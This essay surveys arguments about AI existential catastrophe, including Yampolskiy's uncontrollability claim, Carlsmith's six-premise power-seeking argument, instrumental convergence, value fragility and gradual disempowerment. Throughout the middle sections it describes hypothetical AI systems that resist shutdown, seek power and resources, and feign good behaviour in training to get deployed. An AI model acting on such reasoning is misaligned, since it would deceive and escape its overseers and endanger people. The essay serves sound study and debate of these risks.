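# The most likely ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and whether such a catastrophe can be prevented

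## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what "unavoidable" means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control that humanity can never recover from. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated it for more than two decades, and in 2026 the debate reached a much wider public. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned that rogue versions of a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

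People who take the risk seriously disagree about whether AI systems would seize control, people would hand it over gradually, or some people would use AI against the rest. They also disagree about prevention. Many think good engineering and good policy can lower the risk, while others, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, hold that nobody could prevent the catastrophe once a sufficiently capable AI existed. Both disputes depend on what "existential" and "unavoidable" mean, and people use each word in several different ways.

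### Three endpoints

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, which separated endurable disasters from terminal ones. Endurable disasters may be very destructive but leave people able to recover or cope, while terminal ones annihilate their victims or cripple them permanently. The usual definition now comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastic and lasting damage to what that life could become.

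That definition does not include a death toll. Bostrom borrows a comparison from Derek Parfit, another philosopher, who asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent everything humanity might have done in the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom adds that the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely show on a graph of world population.

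*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophe into three endpoints. This is useful because evidence that AI could cause one of them is not by itself evidence that it could cause the others.

*Extinction* means that no living human being remains. A disaster can kill most people and still fall well short of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes a disagreement among climate modellers about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even on the higher estimate, some three billion people would survive. Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in Scientific American in 2025 that some people would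 also survive a nuclear war started by an AI system and could rebuild the population.

*Irreversible collapse* means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilisation. Suppose the same war also brought down governments, industry and communications on every continent. Bostrom thinks survivors would eventually rebuild even after that, so he concludes that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why recovery would not occur. The essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* describes a "grace period" in which survivors could live off leftover supplies while they learned to do without them. Two disasters that kill the same number of people can therefore belong in different categories, if only one destroys the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild. A slow recovery doesn't make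 a collapse irreversible, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a society that has not recovered by a particular date may still recover later.

*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose any real say over the future. If a military AI system killed billions and ruled the survivors for thirty years, until they shut it down and restored their own institutions, this would not count under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, because the loss of control was temporary. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the start of the regime, even though perhaps nobody had died by then, because humanity's prospects were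 gone from that point on.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the scenario so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes the kind of event it was meant to capture. If it does count and people later escape, the "permanent" loss was temporary. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability. The question remains open, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several rival definitions. Under the stricter wording, which includes "never recover", anyone who says that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is predicting both the harm and the failure of every later attempt to undo it.

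Sienicki and Sienicki write this down as a sum. Let *c* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and *q* the probability that humanity, having suffered one, still avoids all three endpoints. Let *g* be the probability that humanity reaches an endpoint without any such catastrophe, for example by losing influence gradually. The total probability of an existential outcome is then

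*p* = *c* × (1 − *q*) + *g*.

As a made-up example, someone who estimates *c* at 20%, *q* at 95% and *g* at 3% gets a total of 4%. Only one of those four percentage points comes from the violent disaster that most people picture.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and p(doom)

Most of the scenarios involve *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some definitions are broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, also includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A claim about superintelligence may therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

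*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without hating people or being conscious.

*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people who give a figure mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who give the same figure may therefore be predicting different outcomes.

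Writers on the subject repeatedly describe three kinds of pathway. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's will. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. In *human misuse*, a person, group or government uses AI to seize lasting power or to kill on a large scale. Axios lists only two paths that experts generally worry about, loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon. Gradual disempowerment is less dramatic, and *g* in the sum above mainly represents it.

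### The argument that nobody can prevent it

Yampolskiy, who teaches at the University of Louisville and was one of the earliest AI safety researchers, believes that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) contains the long written version of his argument. He restated it on 1 September 2026 in an interview with Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification. The steps of the argument are as follows.

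1. AI's intellectual power has no practical limit.
2. A weaker mind cannot reliably constrain a far stronger one.
3. Safeguards on the stronger mind must hold forever, and one failure is enough.
4. Therefore nobody can prevent the catastrophe.

The word "practical" in the opening premise matters because Yampolskiy's argument requires only that any limit on intelligence be too high to protect anyone, not that intelligence be infinite. He spoke of a system "a million times smarter" than people. Hagens, who works on energy and resources, asked whether shortages of power, metals and water might halt AI development. Yampolskiy granted that resources are finite, but answered that AI is already so close to human level that developers will pass that level before they reach the resource limit, and that the cost of running the models keeps falling.

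Yampolskiy argues that a less intelligent agent cannot control a more intelligent one indefinitely, and he starts from how people control each other. He told Hagens that nobody has ever produced a safe human being, since employees steal data and spouses cheat despite morals, laws and lie detectors. Society copes because people are roughly equal in intelligence, so a group can restrain any one member, and a superintelligence would end that equality. His 2022 paper adds that any mechanism controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, so it would need a controller of its own, and so on without end. He also puts the burden of proof on his opponents, since he knows of no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely.

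He returns most often to the demand that safeguards never fail, which he compares to the search for a perpetual motion machine. In September he said that AI developers are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine which will never, ever have a single slip up". It would have to work no matter how much the AI improved itself, who attacked it or what new data it encountered. A quotation in *Designing for perpetual control* shows that he has used the comparison since at least 2024.

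In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reconstruct an earlier version of this argument, using a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yampolskiy's. In their reconstruction, permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. This supports the conclusion only if we add a premise Yampolskiy left unstated, that no one has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. He also argues that formal verification (a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property) can approach certainty but never reach it, and that a system that rewrites itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the original covers them.

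Their argument also depends heavily on the premise that existential risks allow no second chance, whereas a company can recover from an ordinary security breach. Yampolskiy's opponents dispute this premise. Koçak and colleagues compared his chain of reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have with earlier technologies.

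A safeguard can fail without causing an existential catastrophe, and what else must happen depends on the kind of catastrophe. Yampolskiy wrote in 2022 that loss of control need not mean existential risk; it means that the superintelligence "decides everything" and people are no longer in charge. If people never regain control, that meets the definition of permanent disempowerment, even if the machine is benevolent. An argument for extinction also needs a premise about what the machine would do. Yampolskiy supplied one in the 2026 interview, saying that after a loss of control it is only a question of time before the AI "decides to do something with us".

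### Four readings of "unavoidable"

Koçak and colleagues summarize the conclusion of Yampolskiy's argument as the claim that permanent safety cannot be guaranteed. A person could agree with that and still expect things to go well. "Unavoidable" can mean at least four claims of very different strength.

The weakest is the *residual-risk claim* that people can never reduce the risk to exactly zero. Bostrom accepts this for existential risk in general, since a physical upheaval that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach the Earth at any moment. In one place in his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy concludes only that advanced AI will always carry some risk. He told Hagens that some people in his field reply that this is obvious, because everyone knows that no software is safe.

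The *verification claim* is that no general method can certify that an advanced AI is safe. It doesn't follow from the residual-risk claim. Even if engineers had a sound method for proving that a program does what they intended, some risk would remain, because thieves could steal and alter the program or a faulty chip could corrupt it.

The *near-certainty claim* is that catastrophe will almost certainly follow once superintelligence exists. The absence of a certificate doesn't establish this. An example Bostrom uses to explain what probability means also applies here. A cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there, but it may still be empty. And even if no general method can verify every program, people may still be able to verify particular ones. Yampolskiy himself says people can completely verify a simple program for playing tic-tac-toe. To get from "nobody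 can check" to "it will almost certainly go wrong", he needs a claim about the systems themselves. He makes two claims of this kind: that safe designs, if they existed, would be such a tiny minority of all possible minds that nobody would find one by luck, and that no design for a controllable superintelligence exists.

The *inevitable-development claim* is that people will build superintelligence whatever anyone does to stop them. Near-certainty doesn't imply this, because it only concerns what happens *if* superintelligence exists. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely given superintelligence, but that there is only a 10% chance anyone ever builds it, should put the probability of catastrophe by this route at about 10%. Inevitable development doesn't imply near-certainty either, since an optimist can think superintelligence is inevitable and look forward to it.

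Yampolskiy accepts the near-certainty claim but rejects the inevitable-development claim. His p(doom), which he has put above 99%, is conditional on superintelligence being built. When Hagens asked whether it had changed, he replied that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared this to building a perpetual motion machine, whose odds anyone would put at zero, and said the number of nines in his figure measures nothing. Hagens's team calls it an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast in the notes to the episode, *Don't Build Gods*.

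He is much less fatalistic about development. "Not doing things is very easy," he told Hagens. He thinks people could get most of the benefits from narrow systems, such as a model that only folds proteins. He concedes that if one company stops alone, others will take its place, so everyone has to stop at the same time, under pressure from the United States and China. In 2022 he asked only for a willingness to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. He now wants a permanent ban and thinks a pause is not enough, which fits his premises, because extra time would help only if researchers could use it to find a safe design. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same, could start around 2027, though he does not know how long the process would take.

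## The argument that misaligned AI would take control

Yampolskiy's argument for extinction depends on a premise about what a superintelligent machine would do once people lost control of it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney traces the best-known candidate for this premise to Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. If its goal conflicted with what people want, it would also have a reason to take power from them, and a capable enough system might succeed.

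### From training to takeover

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument in detail. Carlsmith argues that the way developers train AI systems could give them the wrong goals.

Developers usually train a modern system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it until the scores go up, rather than writing its goals by hand, so training selects for whatever scores well. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. Carlsmith mentions a boat-racing program that earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks over and over. Even when the score measures exactly what the developers want, the system can learn the wrong goal. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system may learn to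 look for green arrows instead of exits, and nobody will notice the mistake until it meets a maze with the arrow somewhere else. This is often compared to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but produced people with other goals, many of whom use birth control.

A wrong goal matters more in a system that plans. Carlsmith limits his argument to systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems must also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He expects strong incentives to build such systems because many valuable tasks seem to need planning. Tarsney points out that developers already build language models into agents that take an objective in plain English, draw up a plan and carry it out.

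Misalignment doesn't by itself lead to takeover. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that manages an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be more worrying if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it. The reason to expect such behavior is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means.

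Suppose an AI system can either let its operators switch it off or stay on. If it stays on, it can bring about one of three outcomes: a warehouse full of paperclips, a library of mathematical proofs, or a forest. If they switch it off, none of these happens, which is a fourth outcome. Nobody knows the system's goal, so we treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. Of the 24 possible rankings, 18 have paperclips, proofs or the forest at the top. The system therefore has a reason to stay on in three cases out of four, although none of these goals is about survival.

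Now suppose that money would let the system bring about six more outcomes. It would then have to stay on to reach nine of the ten outcomes it might most prefer, and it would need the money to reach six. If it can get the money without giving anything up, it has a reason to do so under most goals.

Bostrom's list of such means also includes better reasoning, better technology and protection against changes to one's goals. Carlsmith cites a small demonstration by OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them.

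A system with the wrong goal may also have a reason to conceal it. If developers correct systems that misbehave and deploy those that behave well, behaving well in training is useful for many long-term goals. A system that behaves well only to get deployed can earn the same scores as one with the right goals. Carlsmith adds that the deceptive system might keep behaving well long after deployment, until it was less likely to be corrected. But he considers this a fairly specific pattern, because the system's goals must extend beyond training, deployment must serve them well enough to make the pretence worthwhile, and the pretence must fool people who are looking for it.

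The last step of the argument concerns whether a misaligned system would be capable of taking control. A power-seeking system would try to stop people from containing the damage, unlike a melted-down nuclear reactor, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a single system takes over the world, since many failures could add up. A takeover also would not necessarily mean extinction. Tarsney lists several reasons why a successful bid for power might be catastrophic: the loss of human power could itself be a catastrophe, the system could use its power for a terrible goal, or it could kill or enslave people to remove a threat.

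### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The table below gives his figures from 2021. The middle columns show what happens to the total if one premise changes and the other five stay the same. The last column has the figures of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI. He gave them in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

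| Premise | Carlsmith | Total if this premise is certain | Total if this premise is 10% likely | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 90% |
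| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | | **69%** |

Carlsmith's total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Changing any one of these probabilities cannot raise the total above 13%, so anyone who thinks this catastrophe likely must disagree with him about several premises. But one very low probability is enough to make the total negligible. Using low and high estimates throughout, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

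The two premises at 40% have the most room to rise. On alignment, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment. On disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human control. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, though he was pessimistic about international coordination.

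These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 Carlsmith thought there was a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build the relevant systems by 2070. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other four figures gets 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% in May 2022. The product of his original figures was also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because it excludes catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

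### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they compare the title to telling a friend who is about to drink poison "You'll die!", which doesn't express complete certainty. But they do think it overwhelmingly likely that AI would kill everyone if people rushed to build systems smarter than themselves. They expect such an AI to consume the Earth's resources in pursuit of some other goal.

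MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Soares is similarly confident, giving five of Carlsmith's six premises probabilities of 90% or more. Most of the hope in his estimate comes from the remaining premise, since the technology could take longer than he expects.

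Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about the premises on alignment and disempowerment. If Carlsmith accepted Soares's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the other four, his overall estimate would rise to about 27%.

Soares thinks people will fail at alignment if it is too hard to finish between the day one team builds a sufficiently capable system and the day someone deploys one carelessly, even if it isn't extraordinarily hard. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code has no bugs. He also predicts that if a system drew up plans to kill people, its developers would retrain it until the plans stopped showing up in their tests, which would hide the problem without fixing it. Carlsmith expects researchers to have longer, with years to work on systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. He also doubts that deployment is a single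 irreversible step, because people can try systems in limited settings and withdraw them.

Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to kill everyone, so a useful warning may never come. If one did, he expects people to waste it, as he thinks they wasted the coronavirus pandemic as a warning about biological research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, governments might ban AI research or threaten to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change minds, but thought it too specific an outcome to be likely.

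Soares also believes that Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps pushes the answer down whatever the subject. Someone who gives each step about 50%, to look reasonably uncertain, will get 12.5% from three steps but only 1.6% from six. He adds that survival may also require several things to go right. If it requires 20 years of preparation, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, and their chances are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

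Carlsmith replied that multiplying probabilities is right when a prediction really does require many separate things, such as that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions. But he conceded that the later premises may be more closely linked than his figures implied, since a world where rogue AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to losing control. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 5%, but not to replace it with 69%, which depends on Soares's own views about alignment and human competence.

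Yudkowsky and Soares come close to claiming that catastrophe is nearly certain, but their claim is more limited than Yampolskiy's. MIRI predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. Yampolskiy thinks no controllable design exists, in which case more time would help little.

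### Would AI systems seek that much power?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but thinks the takeover argument needs the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

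Carlsmith had already answered a related objection, that most humans aren't especially hungry for power. He wrote that most people would gain too little from devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than its rivals might gain power just as easily. This only partly answers Thorstad, because the robbery he imagines would also be easy, and his values still stop him from committing it. Carlsmith agrees that objectives matter, and he assumes problematic ones when he predicts power-seeking, so the two disagree largely about how bad the objectives would be.

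Thorstad thinks an AI's goals would have to be very bad for it to try to take control. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it shouldn't be expected to overthrow humanity for tea. To support the argument, a system must care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it is willing to disempower humanity for its other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it induces tumours in every living person to speed up the trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that language models understand instructions too well to make the mistake in Russell's example, and that the known cases of badly mislearned goals mostly involve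 very simple systems.

Carlsmith also replies to this in his report. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because that understanding makes them more capable, but he thinks the hard part is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Thorstad himself observes that a system seeking to disempower humans would hardly help itself by saying so. A polite refusal in a conversation is therefore weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do, though it does count against the older picture of a machine that carries out a badly worded instruction literally.

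Thorstad also criticises theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who generalised the kind of counting in the paperclip example. Roughly, they proved that if one choice keeps open more possible futures than another, reshuffling how much an agent values each future will favour the first choice at least as often as the second. Shutdown leaves only one future, so most reshufflings favour staying on.

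Thorstad replies with a thought experiment. In the paperclip example, engineers could replace "off" with "Dreamland", a set of 27 harmless internal states, such as 27 ways of counting sheep, that the system could never leave. Dreamland would then contain 27 of the 30 possible favourites, so by the same counting, nine in ten systems would choose to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy fix. If they would not, because a sophisticated system would value all 27 states much alike, then counting futures is a poor guide to behaviour.

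Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could swap the values he places on the two acts, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up to be a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to choose a crime. This is a strong objection to the counting, because treating every ranking as equally likely represents ignorance about a system's goals, and developers who train a system try to make some goals much more likely than others.

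Tarsney defends the claim that power is useful for most possible goals, but he also proves that this often predicts little. Without information about an agent's goals, there is no general way to rank all its options by how much power they give. For instance, nobody could say whether an unknown agent would rather own a paper mill or a newspaper. Tarsney finds the thesis more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite. If he is right, instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of the powerful systems people fear than that of weak ones. He doesn't endorse the whole takeover argument, though, and thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

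*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that randomly chosen desires produce only a bias towards certain choices. The paper derives the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It concedes that this does not predict what the agent will do, because the size of the incentive is unknown. The reply therefore does not establish Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires AI systems to act on the incentive and do enormous damage.

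### How far off would the goals have to be?

If a small error in a system's values could ruin the future, Thorstad's requirement of extreme misalignment would be easy to meet. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile in this way. If an otherwise good description of what people want left out the dislike of boredom, the best possible future by that description might be one pleasant moment repeated forever.

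Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and Yudkowsky's example resembles someone trying to write down human values from memory. Systems that learn from large amounts of data make smaller, more evenly spread errors. People's values also differ, and an AI whose values fell within the human range might do no worse with control of the future than a human stranger would. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its developers' values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

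Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) modelled the worry mathematically in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, people assign a value to every possible state of the world, and the AI system has its own, possibly different, values. Before deployment, researchers check that the two sets of values agree closely enough. The system then optimises the world for its own values with increasing power. Cross and colleagues call the system's values catastrophic if this optimisation drives the world's value, as people judge it, to the lowest possible level.

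Their simplest example is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. There are four possible settings:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three settings out of four, so it passes any test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the states. It then causes the crash, because it values the crash most. A stricter test would catch this, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are over a million, and a test that tolerates a single disagreement among them can still let a catastrophic system through. (People can afford a looser test if they regard several states as perfect, because the system must then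 be wrong about all of those as well.)

In a world with continuously many states, even strict tests fail. Suppose a set of values passes if it differs from human values by more than some tolerance in less than some fraction of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that however small the tolerance and the fraction are, some catastrophic set of values passes. Roughly, one such set matches human values except for a very thin spike at the worst possible state. The spike covers too small a fraction of cases to fail the test, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

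Another of their results concerns systems that value everything people value, but in the wrong proportions. They describe a restaurant system that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible, although it would prefer satisfied customers if satisfying them didn't reduce the number of meals.

These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the test, but Cross and colleagues make clear that the theorems don't show how often training would produce such values. Estimating that would require a probability for each set of values that training could produce. If training favours simple values, which is a natural guess, the probability of any particular set depends heavily on the formal language used to measure simplicity. Cross and colleagues call their own spike unnatural and expect the most natural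 values that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's.

So the result is compatible with Grace's point about faces. She is guessing at what training usually produces, while the theorem is about what a certain kind of test would fail to rule out. It supports the verification claim for tests of that kind, but not the near-certainty claim. It also assumes a system that optimises without limit. Cross and colleagues suggest building *quantilizers* instead, which pick from, say, the best tenth of the available actions rather than always taking the best one.

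### Would takeover be worth the trouble?

Grace also questions whether AI systems with somewhat wrong goals would be the relentless planners that the argument assumes. A thermostat pushes a room towards 20 degrees, but it doesn't seek money or other resources to do this better. She thinks many useful systems could fall between a thermostat and a relentless planner. One might help to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and drawing up plans, without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. If relentless planners tend to cause expensive side effects, customers have a reason to prefer less relentless systems.

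Soares doubts that mild systems could do the hardest work, because designing a machine that works in the real world means concentrating on the few questions that affect the result, and he regards that as already a kind of planning towards a goal. Carlsmith isn't sure. Squirrels store nuts for the winter without any general ability to plan for survival, and some impressive AI abilities might be just as narrow. Grace also imagined a future in which most customers wanted systems that only turn an input into an output, as image generators do. The language agents Tarsney describes make that version of her objection weaker than it was in 2022, but their existence doesn't show how consistently they pursue a goal in circumstances their developers didn't foresee.

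An AI system with only short-term goals has less use for power. Grace writes that someone who cares only about winning their current chess game shouldn't spend time saving up for better chess lessons. Carlsmith agrees that short-term goals look safer and considers them a promising target for developers. It is unclear whether training AI on tasks that take months or years would also produce goals that last that long.

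Even a long-term goal may not make takeover worthwhile. Grace says she would like some good romance and ruling the universe might help, but the effort would be absurdly out of proportion. The usual reply is that takeover would be far easier for a superintelligence than for her. She accepts this but asks whether it would be so much easier that takeover goes from a laughable plan to the best one available. Nobody has measured this, and the answer depends on the goal, the system's other options and how well people defend themselves. Carlsmith's example of a billion-dollar cheque shows only that the answer changes when gaining power takes almost no effort.

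Grace also doubts that intelligence brings as much power as the argument implies. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because he benefits from discoveries people have shared over thousands of years. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat smarter than the best human would therefore not outdo a whole society. It might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust.

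This is a good reply to scenarios in which a slightly superhuman AI conquers the world within days. It is weaker against scenarios in which large numbers of AI systems work together, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can expand an AI system by connecting more chips.

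Her last objection is that the argument would prove too much, because most of its steps also seem to apply to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people want, and they can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to end human control of the future. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of people, whose abilities limit what a corporation can do and whose values guide it, and that a company staffed entirely by AI would have neither restraint. Grace accepts that there may be differences like this, but says that anyone making the argument must then state them and show that they matter enough. Her overall judgement in 2022 was that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

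## The argument that people would lose influence gradually

AI might end human control without any plot to seize power, just as corporations sometimes act against the public interest without one. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI would end that dependence. People would hand over jobs and decisions to AI one at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until they could no longer change the direction of their societies.

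### Why institutions serve people

People control institutions deliberately when they vote, sue or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions because institutions need them. A factory owner can't let all the workers starve, and a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks liberal democracy spread because countries that educated and freed their citizens had stronger economies and armies. The argument depends heavily on this reading of history. If moral conviction mattered more than economic and military strength, people's rights might survive after their labour stopped being useful.

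Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, AI that did every job better and more cheaply would take away people's wages and their part in deciding what companies do. In the state, it would replace the taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers whom governments need today.

In culture, AI systems would produce most of what people read and watch. Until now, a set of ideas that stopped its followers from working or staying alive has tended to die out with them. An economy run by machines would keep going whatever people believed, so harmful ideas could spread further. The researcher Tom Davidson accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) but rejects much of the rest of the argument.

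Taxes show how a government's incentives could change. Suppose a government considers cutting off electricity to homes for a few hours a day so that data centres can use it. The cuts would lower wages by 5%, because tired workers get less done, and raise AI companies' profits by 5%. The figures below are invented. They are in billions of dollars a year and assume that tax revenue changes in proportion to wages and profits.

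| | Revenue from wages | Revenue from AI companies | Effect of the power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| After automation | 20 | 380 | −1 + 19 = +18 |

After automation, the government is four times as rich, so it could easily compensate every household, but it no longer loses much if it doesn't.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this situation to that of rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' work. But a state that doesn't need its people's work may still treat them well, especially if it had strong institutions first. Qatar's citizens have little say over who rules them, but they are among the richest people in the world. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. The paper proposes taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that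 AI models process. Governments would have to pass this tax while they still had a reason to. It would give people money, but it would also make governments dependent on AI revenue, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

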